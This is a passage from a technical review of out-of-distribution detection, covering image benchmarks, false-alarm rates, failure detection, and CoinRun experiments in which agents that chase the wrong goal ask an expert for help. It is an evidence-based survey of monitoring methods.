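An AUROC of 0.325 means the detector usually ranks a digit as more novel than a letter. Restyled digits make up 78% of the familiar images, so they dominate the result. If every image counts equally, the softmax score must have ranked a letter as more novel than a restyled digit in only about 17% of pairs. Some of the alarms on restyled digits might still have been useful, since a network trained only on MNIST probably misclassifies many house numbers.

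The team also trained a network to recognize COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source, then counted X-rays from two other sources as familiar. The AUROC for distinguishing CT scans from the chest X-rays was 0.113 with the softmax score and 0.995 with SEM. The differences were smaller when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data, with an average near-OOD AUROC of 0.716 for the softmax score, 0.725 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.757 for SEM.

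SEM tries to subtract an image's style from its novelty score. It assumes that an image's features combine two independent parts, one for content and one for style, so that their probabilities multiply. Dividing the probability of all the features by the probability of the style then leaves the probability of the content. With $h(x)$ for the features near the end of the network and $g(x)$ for the style, the score is

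$$s_{\text{SEM}}(x)=\log p(g(x))-\log p(h(x))$$

The style $g(x)$ consists of the averages and standard deviations of the first layer's outputs, which vary more with contrast and texture than with the object shown. Suppose an ordinary digit has log probabilities of −4 for its style and −10 for all its features, which gives a score of 6. A house number with the same content might have −19 and −25, which also gives 6. A letter in MNIST's style might have −4 and −16, which gives 12.

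The same style measurements, used alone, separated letters from MNIST digits with an AUROC of 0.998. A detector can therefore score well on this standard test by detecting differences in style, without recognizing letters.

Real features do not separate so cleanly into content and style. In the digit benchmark, subtracting the style raised the average AUROC from 0.873 to 0.885 on near-OOD images and from 0.608 to 0.697 on far-OOD ones. Subtraction can also discard useful evidence. When only MNIST digits counted as familiar, SEM detected texture images with an AUROC of 0.773, while every other detector exceeded 0.99. In CoinRun, SEM might cancel part of the effect of a new backdrop. Moving the coin would hardly change the style measurements, so SEM would flag the new position only if the later features encoded it.

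### Full-spectrum results on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues added a full-spectrum track to OpenOOD v1.5. They kept the novel images from the standard ImageNet-1K test and added three groups to the familiar images: the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, the photographs in ImageNet-V2, and 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, which covers 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths.

Most detectors lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC. For maximum softmax probability, near-OOD AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608 and far-OOD AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.723. MOS, which sorts the classes into broader groups during training, lost the least, falling from 0.729 to 0.662. The best near-OOD AUROC was 0.697, from a network trained with AugMix and scored with SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class.

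The classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.2% on ordinary photographs to 54.4% on the whole familiar set, so it must have been even lower on the shifted images alone. Zhang and colleagues argue that these images should count as familiar because a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurry dog unknown. But if the classifier labels the blurry dog as a car, the benchmark still counts an alarm as a mistake. The drop in AUROC therefore reflects both alarms on harmless novelty and warnings that a user would have wanted.

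The problem persists in more recent work. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that, in full-spectrum tests on ImageNet, its method performs comparably to others that adjust a network's activations, except for the older ASH, which performs best. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports results for seven standard detectors on corrupted versions of five image collections. The detectors' average AUROCs ranged from 0.634 to 0.716, and they missed 77% to 85% of the novel images (FPR@95).

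The tests have also changed. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues that if only the familiar images come in several styles, style still differs between familiar and novel images. Its benchmark, ImageNet-FS-X, includes the same kinds of shift in both. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a test that counts shifted photographs from another collection, ObjectNet, as familiar.

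### Why most alarms can be false

When harmful inputs are rare, a detector with reasonable error rates can still produce mostly false alarms. Consider 10,000 inputs with these invented but plausible rates:

| Kind of input | Number | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Harmlessly novel | 2,000 | 40% | 800 |
| Familiar | 7,900 | 5% | 395 |

The detector raises 60 true alarms and 1,195 false ones, so only 4.8% of its alarms are right. It also misses 40 of the 100 harmful inputs. Catching all 100 would raise the share of correct alarms to only 7.7% if the false alarms stayed the same. Flagging harmless novel inputs at the same 5% rate as familiar ones would raise that share to 10.8% without catching any more harmful inputs. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could flag only 60 of the 9,900 harmless inputs, or 0.6%. AUROC does not reflect any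 of this, because it does not depend on how common each kind of input is.

False alarms affect more episodes when a detector checks an agent at every step. Suppose the table describes 10,000 episodes instead of single inputs, each with 20 checks, and one alarm flags an episode. If the checks were independent, a familiar episode would have only a 36% chance of raising no alarm, since 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. The detector would flag 5,068 familiar episodes and practically all of the others, and 1.4% of the flagged episodes would be harmful. With 1,000 checks, the length of a full CoinRun episode, it would flag virtually every episode. Only 1% of the flagged episodes would then be harmful, the same share as if episodes were picked at random.

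Successive frames look alike, so their scores are not independent. If all the checks in an episode agreed, the counts would stay as they are in the table. A developer can avoid guessing where an agent falls between independence and full agreement by recording the highest score in each familiar episode, then setting a threshold that 5% of those episodes exceed. If the checks were independent, this threshold would flag only about one familiar frame in 19,500. The detector would catch fewer harmful episodes at such a high threshold, and its false-alarm rate on harmlessly novel episodes would still be unknown.

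### Flagging errors instead of novelty

One response to false alarms on harmless novelty is to make failure detection the goal, so that a monitor flags the inputs a model gets wrong instead of the unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge monitors by how well they detect these errors.

Brightened photographs show how detecting errors differs from detecting novelty. One of their networks classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at three increasing levels of brightness. There is no obvious level at which to start calling the photographs out-of-distribution. Suppose we call the first level novel and test the network on 10,000 ordinary photographs and 10,000 brightened to that level. It would make 630 errors on the ordinary photographs and 1,960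 on the brightened ones. A perfect novelty detector would flag every brightened photograph. It would catch 76% of the errors, but 80% of its alarms would be for photographs the network classified correctly.

Guérin and colleagues ran a similar calculation on two networks and 27 test sets, which covered new classes, changes in appearance and adversarial attacks. They used the known labels to simulate a perfect novelty detector. Every answer on an image from a new class is an error, but the detector still typically missed more than 7% of all errors in those tests because the networks also misclassified some familiar images. It missed more errors with the other kinds of shift, and many of its alarms were on correct answers. When the researchers compared six real monitors, the ranking depended on whether they tested for novelty or for errors.

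What a monitor is meant to detect also affects how a developer should build it. Monitors usually learn what is normal from all the training data, including examples that the model gets wrong. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When Guérin and colleagues left out misclassified images while fitting one monitor, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its alarms that were right barely changed.

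Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, make the same case with a different measure. They rank inputs from most to least confident, accept the top $k$, and compute the error rate among those. Averaging over every $k$ gives the area under the risk-coverage curve:

$$\text{AURC}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\text{errors among the }k\text{ most confident}}{k}$$

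Suppose a model answers four inputs and gets one wrong. If the wrong answer has the third-highest confidence, the AURC is (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 ≈ 0.146. If it has the lowest, the AURC is 0.063. Lower values are better. Because a more accurate classifier also lowers the AURC, a detector cannot improve its score by making the classifier commit more errors that are easy to spot.

No method that Jaeger and colleagues took from the literature beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of shifts. When they tested a vision transformer on unseen subtypes of known classes, maximum softmax probability had an AURC of 0.105, compared with 0.159 for Mahalanobis distance (lower is better). Mahalanobis distance did better when CIFAR-10 was the familiar dataset and Tiny ImageNet the novel one, at 0.185 against 0.208. Detectors designed for novelty generally performed best only when the new classes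 came from a very different setting.

They also found that rounding had hurt the simple baseline's performance. When a network is very confident, the computer rounds many of its probabilities to exactly 1, so their order is lost. On CIFAR-10, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers raised the baseline's AUROC for detecting a vision transformer's errors from 0.859 to 0.949.

Errors are a better-defined target than novelty, but using them requires knowing which answers are wrong. Guérin and colleagues consider this easy because test sets come with labels, though it is much harder for a deployed system. Labels for last year's shifts do not show how a monitor will perform on next year's, and retraining the model changes which inputs it gets wrong. *TrustLoRA* (2025) adds that covariate shift makes known and unknown classes harder to tell apart, which complicates the task even when labels exist.

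In CoinRun, the failure shows up in the reward for a whole episode, so evaluating a monitor by the agent's errors requires levels where the coin has been moved, along with the true reward on those levels.

### The case for flagging a shift before errors appear

Waiting for errors can be dangerous when a single error may kill someone. Safety engineers define an operational design domain, the conditions under which they have argued that a system is safe. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* points out that this argument no longer holds once the system leaves those conditions. On this view, if a self-driving car meets heavier fog than its designers anticipated, an alarm is correct even if the car is still driving well.

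A short run of good performance is also weak evidence. If a vision system gets 1% of foggy frames wrong, it has about a 5% chance of getting all 300 right in a sample of 300 independent frames. Frames from one drive are not independent, so 300 correct ones would be even weaker evidence.

Several authors want detectors to catch changes in appearance for a related reason. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that a network's results may be unreliable after a covariate shift, and it tests how well detectors flag such shifts. As a compromise, the 2021 survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues proposes that a detector should flag whatever a model cannot generalize to or its designer does not want it to generalize to. This definition depends on the design domain, which someone has to specify.

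An alarm can be about conditions rather than individual decisions, so a car could warn its operator once when the fog thickens instead of flagging thousands of frames. In the brightness example, most answers remained correct at the first level, but the error rate roughly tripled, from 6.3% to 19.6%. An operator would want to know about this increase even though most alarms on individual photographs would be false. Guérin and colleagues mention a definition that fits this use, where a set of images counts as out-of-distribution if accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit.

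Covariate shift can matter in medical images, but detectors find it unevenly. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using photographs without pen marks or colour charts. They then tested whether detectors flagged photographs with these marks or charts. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 0.77 for red ink, which resembles the lesions, but only about 0.64 for ink in other colours. The maximum softmax probability performed almost the same on both, at about 0.70 and 0.69.

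The researchers attribute the gap to directions in which the training features vary a lot. Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to those directions, and changes in ink colour tend to fall along them. The researchers recoloured the charts in the photographs to rule out other differences between the images. A detector's alarms can therefore depend on a mark's colour, even when the colour doesn't affect the diagnosis.

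### Training for robustness and rejection together

If a model handled restyled inputs correctly, they would be harmless, and its detector would need to reject only new classes. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) pursues both goals. For example, a driving system trained in sunny weather should still recognize a car in snow but reject a deer, a class it never learned. The method trains on labelled familiar data and unlabelled "wild" data from deployment, which mixes familiar inputs, restyled ones and new classes. The developer must therefore have collected some wild data after the shift began.

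Whether detecting new classes conflicts with staying accurate on altered images depends on the training method. In Li and colleagues' experiments, outlier exposure improved detection but made the network less accurate on altered images. AugMix improved both in OpenOOD v1.5. On images from the full-spectrum track, it raised accuracy from 54.4% to 57.5% and SHE's near-OOD AUROC from 0.612 to 0.697, though it barely changed SHE's far-OOD score.

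The same change in training can also help one detector and harm another. Anthony and colleagues retrained their skin classifiers with strong random changes of colour and brightness. Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 points at detecting both red ink and ink in other colours. The maximum softmax probability got 11 points worse on red ink, and ASH got 30 points worse on the other colours.

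In *Theoretical Grounding of Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Reinforcement Learning Optimizer*, Sekeh and Zhang (2026) study a model that keeps adapting as its surroundings change. An update that improves accuracy now may weaken the detector later, so they propose correcting each update using a learned estimate of how many new-class inputs the detector will miss. The work is theoretical, and they leave tests on standard benchmarks for later.

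Their formulas help to show when the aims conflict. Suppose training changes only the last layer, with a small step size $\eta$. A step that teaches the model the correct label $y$ for a restyled image $x$ changes the energy score of a new-class image $x'$ by approximately

$$\Delta s_{\text{energy}}(x')\approx-\eta\,\big(e_y-p(x)\big)^{\top}p(x')\;h(x)^{\top}h(x')$$

Here $p$ gives the model's probabilities for each class, $h$ gives the features, and $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Suppose a classifier of dogs and cats gives a sketch of a dog probabilities of 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat, and gives a fox 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose also that the two images have similar features, with $h(x)^\top h(x')=1$. The product is 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.24, so a training step on the sketch lowers the fox's energy by 0.24$\eta$ and makes the fox seem more familiar. If the fox's probabilities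 had been 0.2 for dog and 0.8 for cat, the same step would have raised its energy by the same amount.

Sekeh and Zhang's main theorem assumes what they call a gradient conflict, but the assumption has the sign that holds when learning restyled images also helps the detector. The condition they derive for a last-layer model has the opposite sign, which holds when the two aims conflict. The theorem therefore does not show that their correction would work when learning a new style makes new classes look familiar.

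Even a method that achieved both aims would not have to reject a moved coin or a new backdrop in CoinRun, since neither introduces a new class.

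## What happened when detectors were tried on the moved coin

Image benchmarks don't show whether a detector would flag a familiar object in an unusual place. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this on CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They let an agent trained on ordinary levels ask an expert for help on levels with a moved coin, and used novelty scores to decide when it should ask. Ideally, the agent would ask as soon as a coin appeared in the middle of a level, while the coin was still easy to collect.

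The researchers trained two agents with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The "weak agent" trained on levels with the coin at the far right. The expert, which stood in for a human supervisor, trained on levels with the coin in random places. The researchers then ran the weak agent on random-coin levels and computed a score at every time step. When the score crossed a threshold, the expert chose the move for that step only. Each experiment covered 1,000 level seeds.

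The team set the thresholds at percentiles of the weak agent's scores, recorded only on ordinary levels. If the threshold is the 20th percentile of confidence, the agent asks for help whenever its confidence is as low as in the least confident 20% of training steps. The percentile is therefore the false-alarm rate on familiar frames.

Helping the agent takes a supervisor's time, and how much that matters depends on the application. Trinh and colleagues therefore did not penalize requests for help in the reward. Instead, they plotted the average reward against the share of steps on which the agent asked for help, which lets readers compare two methods at the same share.

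### Asking when the agent is unsure

Five of the scores came from the weak agent's choice of moves: the highest probability, the highest logit, the probability of the move the agent picked, the logit of that move, and the entropy. The agent picks its move at random according to the probabilities, so it doesn't always pick the most likely one. If it gives moving right a probability of 0.7 and jumping 0.2, and then picks the jump, the highest probability is 0.7 but the probability of the picked move is 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, only the second score would lead to a request.

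The agent collected more coins with any of the five detectors than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely. The five detectors did not differ significantly. But Trinh and colleagues examined individual runs and found that most requests for help came at the far right wall, after the agent had missed the coin. The agent rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of the level.

One interpretation they offer is that the agent realizes at the wall that there is no coin. A simpler explanation is that training had done little to settle which move the agent should make there. Training episodes ended as soon as the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so it had seldom, if ever, stood at the wall with nothing to collect. On this reading, the scores responded to a new situation that resulted from missing the coin.

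A late request for help can still be useful in CoinRun because the coin stays where it was, but it comes too late in tasks where the mistake cannot be undone. An agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained to pursue several candidate goals went back for a coin it had passed. In this experiment, however, the expert controlled only one step at a time, so the weak agent could undo a step to the left by moving right again. Going back would probably take many requests in a row.

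The thresholds provide another clue. If a moved coin made the agent much less confident overall, a threshold at the 20th percentile of training scores would lead to requests on far more than 20% of steps in the new levels. Trinh and colleagues found that the share of steps with a request stayed very close to the chosen percentile. Taken over all steps, the scores were therefore distributed much as they had been in training. If the two distributions were identical, the AUROC for telling steps in moved-coin levels from steps in ordinary ones would be 0.5. (This is only a rough inference, since the expert's moves also changed which situations the agent reached.)

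### Unusual pictures and random requests

The team next tried Deep SVDD, the learned-sphere detector, fitting it to observations from the weak agent's runs on ordinary levels. One version used the raw image, and the other used the representation of the image from the weak agent's second-to-last layer. They hoped a coin in the middle of a level would get a high score straight away, since no training image contained one.

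Both versions led to higher rewards than the five action-based scores, though the raw-image version was barely better. Trinh and colleagues suggest its advantage was small because the coin covers too few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. The earlier pixel arithmetic is consistent with this, since moving an ordinary obstacle changed the image twice as much as moving the coin.

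They then compared all these methods with an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step. Asking at random clearly beat the action-based scores and did about as well as Deep SVDD.

The timing of requests can explain why a method that ignores the input does so well. Suppose an agent spends 20 steps of a 200-step episode near the coin, 80 elsewhere in the level and 100 at the wall. Asking at random on 20% of steps gives 40 requests on average, 4 of them near the coin, with only about a 1% chance that none falls there. A score that leads to 40 requests at the wall takes as much of the expert's time but gives the agent no help near the coin. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests did well for this reason. Deep SVDD on the agent's representation also led to requests throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between those requests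 and a coin appearing in the middle.

Doing better than an agent without help is therefore weak evidence of detection. The paper shows that help from an expert reduces the damage from goal misgeneralization, and that none of the seven scores was clearly better than chance for deciding when to ask for help.

### Help policies trained on the moved coin

To find out whether any method could do much better than these poor results, Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two more policies directly on the moved-coin levels. At each step, each policy chooses whether the weak agent or the expert acts. The researchers call these policies "skylines" because they show what is achievable. A developer could not normally train one, because training requires the new levels, their rewards and the expert in advance.

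One skyline received the raw image and the other received the weak agent's representation. Both far outperformed every other way of asking for help, and both even outperformed the expert playing alone. They differed in how often they called on the expert:

| Input to the help policy | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weak agent's representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

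The image-based policy called the expert only when a coin was present and otherwise left the weak agent to run and jump, which it already did well. The other policy seemed to ignore the coin's position and tended to call the expert near ledges, where the agent must choose whether to jump and how far. Trinh and colleagues confirmed that the coin lay on a ledge in a sizable share of the training data. A policy with no information about the coin could therefore earn a high reward by calling the expert at ledges, because the expert would steer towards the coin.

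This second policy shows why reward is a poor measure of detection. It earned more than the expert even though it called for help less often when a coin was present. Reward also depends on how good the expert is, how early it takes over and whether its moves prevent deaths unrelated to the coin.

Request rates are not a good measure of detection either. If each request counts as an alarm for a coin, the AUROC is

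$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac12\,(1+r_{\text{present}}-r_{\text{absent}})$$

where $r$ is the share of steps with a request. This gives about 0.56 for the image-based policy and 0.46 for the other. By this measure the image-based policy is hardly better than guessing, although its requests plainly depend on the coin. It made few requests because a few expert moves were enough. If a coin were in view for 20 steps and the policy called the expert independently on 11.4% of them, the chance of at least one call would be 91%.

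### Does the agent's representation contain the coin?

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's representation does not capture the coin's existence. That would explain why the action-based scores and the second version of Deep SVDD failed, since both depend on the agent's internal state. They also suggest that PPO fails to capture parts of the world that are not immediately relevant to reward, and that any method added to such an agent without further supervision will be fundamentally limited.

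Their results are consistent with the representation lacking the coin, but most of them would look the same if it contained the coin. Even then, the action-based scores and Deep SVDD might not respond to the coin, for the reasons given earlier. The image-based policy did not call the expert on 88.6% of steps with a coin present, even though the coin was in the image, so a failure to call the expert does not show that the coin is missing from a policy's input.

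The strongest evidence that the representation lacked information about the coin comes from the help policy trained on it. Using any such information would presumably have raised the policy's reward. However, calling the expert near ledges already worked very well, so using the coin may have added little. Reinforcement learning can also settle on a good strategy and never find a better one. The policy's behaviour therefore suggests that information about the coin was hard to extract from the representation, but doesn't show that it was absent.

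This policy called the expert more than twice as often when the coin was absent. The two rates would be equal if the representation contained no trace of the coin or of anything that tends to accompany it. The ledges do not obviously explain the difference, because if coins often lie on ledges, calling the expert near ledges should produce more requests when a coin is present. Scenes with and without a coin may differ in some other way, such as how far along the level the agent is. Erasing only the coin from an image would show whether the coin itself made any difference.

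A more direct test is to train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier that predicts something about the game from a network's activations. For CoinRun, a researcher could train a probe to distinguish images with a coin in mid-level from copies with the coin erased, using only the weak agent's second-to-last layer. High accuracy on new images would show that the layer contains information about whether the coin is there. Trinh and colleagues do not report such a test.

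*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) studies an agent rewarded for finding cheese in the maze game. The researchers made 2,000 mazes with cheese on one particular square and 2,000 without, then trained probes on the network's layers to detect the cheese. The probes' F1 scores combine the share of cheeses a probe finds with how often it is right when it reports one. These scores were close to 100% at the outputs of the main convolutional blocks, which process the image. They were much lower near the end of the network, at 68% in a fully connected layer, 81% at the outputs for choosing a move and 3% at the output that estimates future reward.

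On a balanced set, a probe that always answered "cheese" would score 67%, so 68% is hardly better. Yet if the network computes its move outputs from that layer, as seems likely, any information a probe can find in the outputs must also be in the layer. The probe at the earlier layer would then have missed information that was there, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. The drop also matters when choosing a layer for a detector, because an object may have become hard to find by the second-to-last layer.

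*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), which studies a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle, notes that a probe's success does not show that the network uses the information. The researchers therefore edited the network's internal numbers and counted how often the agent's move changed accordingly. A detector needs only a layer that contains information about the coin and a score that responds to that information, whether or not the agent uses it.

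#### A maze agent that tracks the cheese it passes

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that an agent can represent an object and still run past it. The researchers studied a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always in a 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the two, a simple model based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point of choice, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would.

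About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels had activity that followed the cheese around the maze. A channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. To test whether these channels affected the agent's choice, researchers replaced their values with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

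They could even redirect the agent by raising one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. The agent then often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though this did not work for every location. Moving the real cheese affected the agent more than any of these edits, so the network probably had other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers had not found.

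This agent pursued the wrong goal in some mazes while its network tracked the right one, so an agent can run past an object that its network still tracks. But the result may not apply to CoinRun. During training, the cheese could be anywhere within a small region, so its exact position was of some use to the agent. The coin was always beside the end wall, so the agent could find it using the wall alone.

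#### A coin detector in a middle layer

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined a CoinRun agent trained on ordinary levels, with the coin at the end. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, it found a combination of channels that responded strongly to coins, and others that responded to buzzsaws, enemies and platform edges. In one frame, the agent's estimate of future success rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape next to a wall for a coin. PPO had therefore produced a coin feature in at least one CoinRun agent, even though the coin added little information to what the wall already provided.

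When researchers later ran this published network on levels with a moved coin, it ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. They also repeated the search for recognizable features using images from those levels. Several features now included coins, often mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. The levels came from a slightly different version of the game than the network was trained on, which may have affected the result. The network seems to respond to coins, but its response may depend on where they are.

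Hilton and colleagues had much more trouble finding recognizable features in other layers. Later layers seemed to mix several objects in ways that were hard to decipher. Their coin feature is therefore weak evidence about the second-to-last layer, which Trinh and colleagues used.

Failing to find a feature for an object does not show that the network cannot detect it, either. When Hilton and colleagues edited the network to remove its buzzsaw feature, the share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. Making the buzzsaws invisible to the original network raised the share to 32.20%, so the edited network must still have been detecting some buzzsaws by other means.

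Their pictures of the coin feature also show what a detector might track. The agent is always in the centre of the screen, and in training the coin was always ahead of it, so no coin appeared in the left half of the image. A detector that tracked the feature's position could easily flag a coin on the left, but the coin would appear there only after the agent had passed it. A coin on the right with no wall near it would appear earlier, but a detector would have to track the coin and the wall together to flag it.

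Langosco and colleagues have weaker evidence from their own agent. They calculated how strongly each pixel influenced the critic's estimate of future reward. The end wall had more influence than the coin, but they could not rule out that the coin had some. The actor and critic share the convolutional part of the network, so information about the coin that helps either of them is available to both. The finding that a coin left the critic's average estimate unchanged applies only to the critic's output and does not show whether the layers below it represent the coin.

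This evidence makes it likely that some CoinRun agents represent the coin in their middle layers, but it is unknown whether the weak agent's second-to-last layer did. If earlier layers represent the coin, a developer could try a detector that uses those layers, although it would still need some basis for treating the coin as more important than the background. If no layer represents it, the detector has to use the image itself or another network.

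### A wider test of asking for help

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to 19 environments. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"), has three grid puzzles, 11 video games from the same collection as CoinRun and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. A "novice" has mastered the training tasks, and an expert can take over at any step on the test tasks. Without access to the expert or the test tasks, the developer has to choose a rule for when to hand over control. A later version of the paper, *YRC-Bench*, calls this setting YRC-0.

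YRC-Bench includes CoinRun, but the shift it tests is from easy levels to hard ones with more complex terrain, not a change in the coin's position. A novice that fails on a hard level has probably lost its skill, so the CoinRun results do not show how well detectors find a moved coin.

Unlike the earlier study, the benchmark deducts points for using the expert. Each step on which the expert acts lowers the score by $\alpha\bar R$, where $\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step and $\alpha$ is a penalty weight between 0 and 1. If an expert typically earns 10 points in 100 steps, $\bar R$ is 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, using the expert for 20 steps deducts 1 point. With $\alpha = 1$, letting the expert act on every step earns about zero. The researchers score each rule over a range of $\alpha$ values.

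None of the 23 methods compared was best in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random again did surprisingly well, beating more sophisticated methods in several environments. The probability of asking was tuned in advance here, so this baseline was slightly less crude than a coin toss.

Danesh and colleagues also compared Deep SVDD with confidence scores, such as the highest probability and entropy. The confidence scores did significantly better in 10 of the 19 environments, whereas Deep SVDD did better in the moved-coin experiment. The kind of shift may explain the difference, since an agent that lacks the skill for a harder level may well become unsure of its moves, but an agent that runs past a coin can remain confident.

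The comparison may also be unfair to Deep SVDD, because the team used the default settings of a standard software package without tuning them. The paper's appendix describes handing over control when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold, which would call the expert for the most familiar inputs. This may be only a writing error, since the main paper describes the usual rule.

#### Choosing a threshold without the new levels

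A developer who cannot see the test tasks still has to decide how often the agent should ask for help. Danesh and colleagues propose simulating the problem on the training tasks, with a less-trained copy of the novice in the novice's role and the real novice in the expert's. The developer tries several thresholds and keeps the one that works best. Methods tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. The simulation requires a rough estimate of how badly the novice will do on the test tasks, and the team left out environments where they could not match the less-trained copy's performance on the training tasks closely enough to the novice's performance on the test tasks.

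This rehearsal would probably select the wrong threshold for the moved coin. A half-trained CoinRun agent fails on ordinary levels because it dies or gets stuck, so the best threshold there would be one that triggers requests for help near obstacles. The stand-in expert is an agent that runs to the right. Neither agent would have to choose between the coin and the end of the level, because the coin is at the end of every rehearsal level.

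To find what limited the methods, Danesh and colleagues replaced one part at a time with an ideal version. Choosing the threshold on the real test tasks helped little in most environments, with CoinRun one of two notable exceptions. Replacing the whole rule with a neural network trained on the test tasks brought large gains in 10 of the 19 environments. They conclude that a threshold on a single score is often too simple a rule, whichever threshold the developer picks.

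Simple scores came close to the ideal in three environments. In one, a grid puzzle, the agent has to cross a gap in a field of lava. The researchers explain that the lethal lava separates the novice's confident moves from its uncertain ones. A detector based on the novice's internal features and move probabilities was among the best methods there. Low confidence can therefore be a good guide to danger in some environments, but it was not for the moved coin.

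The trained help policies also did better in 15 of the 19 environments when their input included the raw image or game state than when it included only the novice's internal features or move probabilities. The advantage was smaller in the grid puzzles, whose observations are already simple. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to do a task on its own does not acquire helpful, easily extracted information about its own uncertainty.

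In the moved-coin experiment, the policy trained on images called the expert only when a coin was present. Deep SVDD, given the same images, did no better than calling the expert at random. The policy had learned from rewards on the new levels that the coin mattered, while Deep SVDD was trained only on ordinary levels.

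## Detecting a shift from its consequences

The detectors that Trinh and colleagues tried on the moved coin used either the current image or the agent's choice of move. The result of a move is further evidence. If a robot tries to drive forward but slides sideways, something has changed, even if its camera image looks ordinary. Some detectors check whether the world responds to actions as it did in training, and others check whether the task is still going well.

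### Sensory and semantic anomalies

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of anomaly that a reinforcement-learning agent can meet. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the distinction. A sensory anomaly, such as a noisy sensor, changes the agent's observations but not the environment. A semantic anomaly, such as a change in wind or gravity, changes the environment's dynamics, the rules by which a state and an action lead to the next state.

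Here, a shift is "semantic" if it changes the dynamics, whether or not it involves a new class. A spacecraft that lands in stronger gravity has undergone such a shift, though a researcher who works on image classifiers would see none if all the objects were familiar. An unfamiliar object that stood in the background would not count, because it would add a new class without changing the dynamics.

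PEDM, short for probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, is a standard detector for changes in the dynamics. It works as follows:

1. The developer records the trained agent in its ordinary environment as a series of transitions. Each transition consists of a state, an action and the state that followed.
2. Several neural networks learn to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each network produces a probability distribution, because the same action can have slightly different results.
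3. During deployment, each network draws several guesses at the next state. The score is the squared distance between the actual next state and the nearest guess.
4. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, which the developer sets using familiar transitions held back from training.

If $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\hat x_{t+1}^{(m,k)}$ is guess number $k$ from network $m$, the score is

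$$s_{\text{PEDM}}(x_t,a_t,x_{t+1})=\min_{m,k}\lVert x_{t+1}-\hat x_{t+1}^{(m,k)}\rVert^2$$

For example, the networks might predict that a spacecraft will fall to a height of 4.9, 5.0 or 5.2 metres. If it falls to 5.1 metres, the nearest prediction is off by 0.1, and the score is the square of that error, 0.01. If weaker gravity leaves it at 5.6 metres, the score is 0.16. A height of 5.6 metres may be ordinary in itself, so a detector that doesn't use the previous state and action could miss the shift.

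*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) replaces the prediction networks with autoencoders, which compress an input and then try to reconstruct it. These autoencoders reconstruct each new state given the previous one, usually badly if the transition was rare in training. The detector uses five of them and records their errors on familiar transitions. It flags a new transition if all five autoencoders' errors exceed a chosen percentile of those recorded errors. With altered physics or disturbed actions in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, its average AUROC was 0.762, compared with 0.648 for PEDM. The gap was smaller for a simulated four-legged robot, at 0.814 against 0.799.

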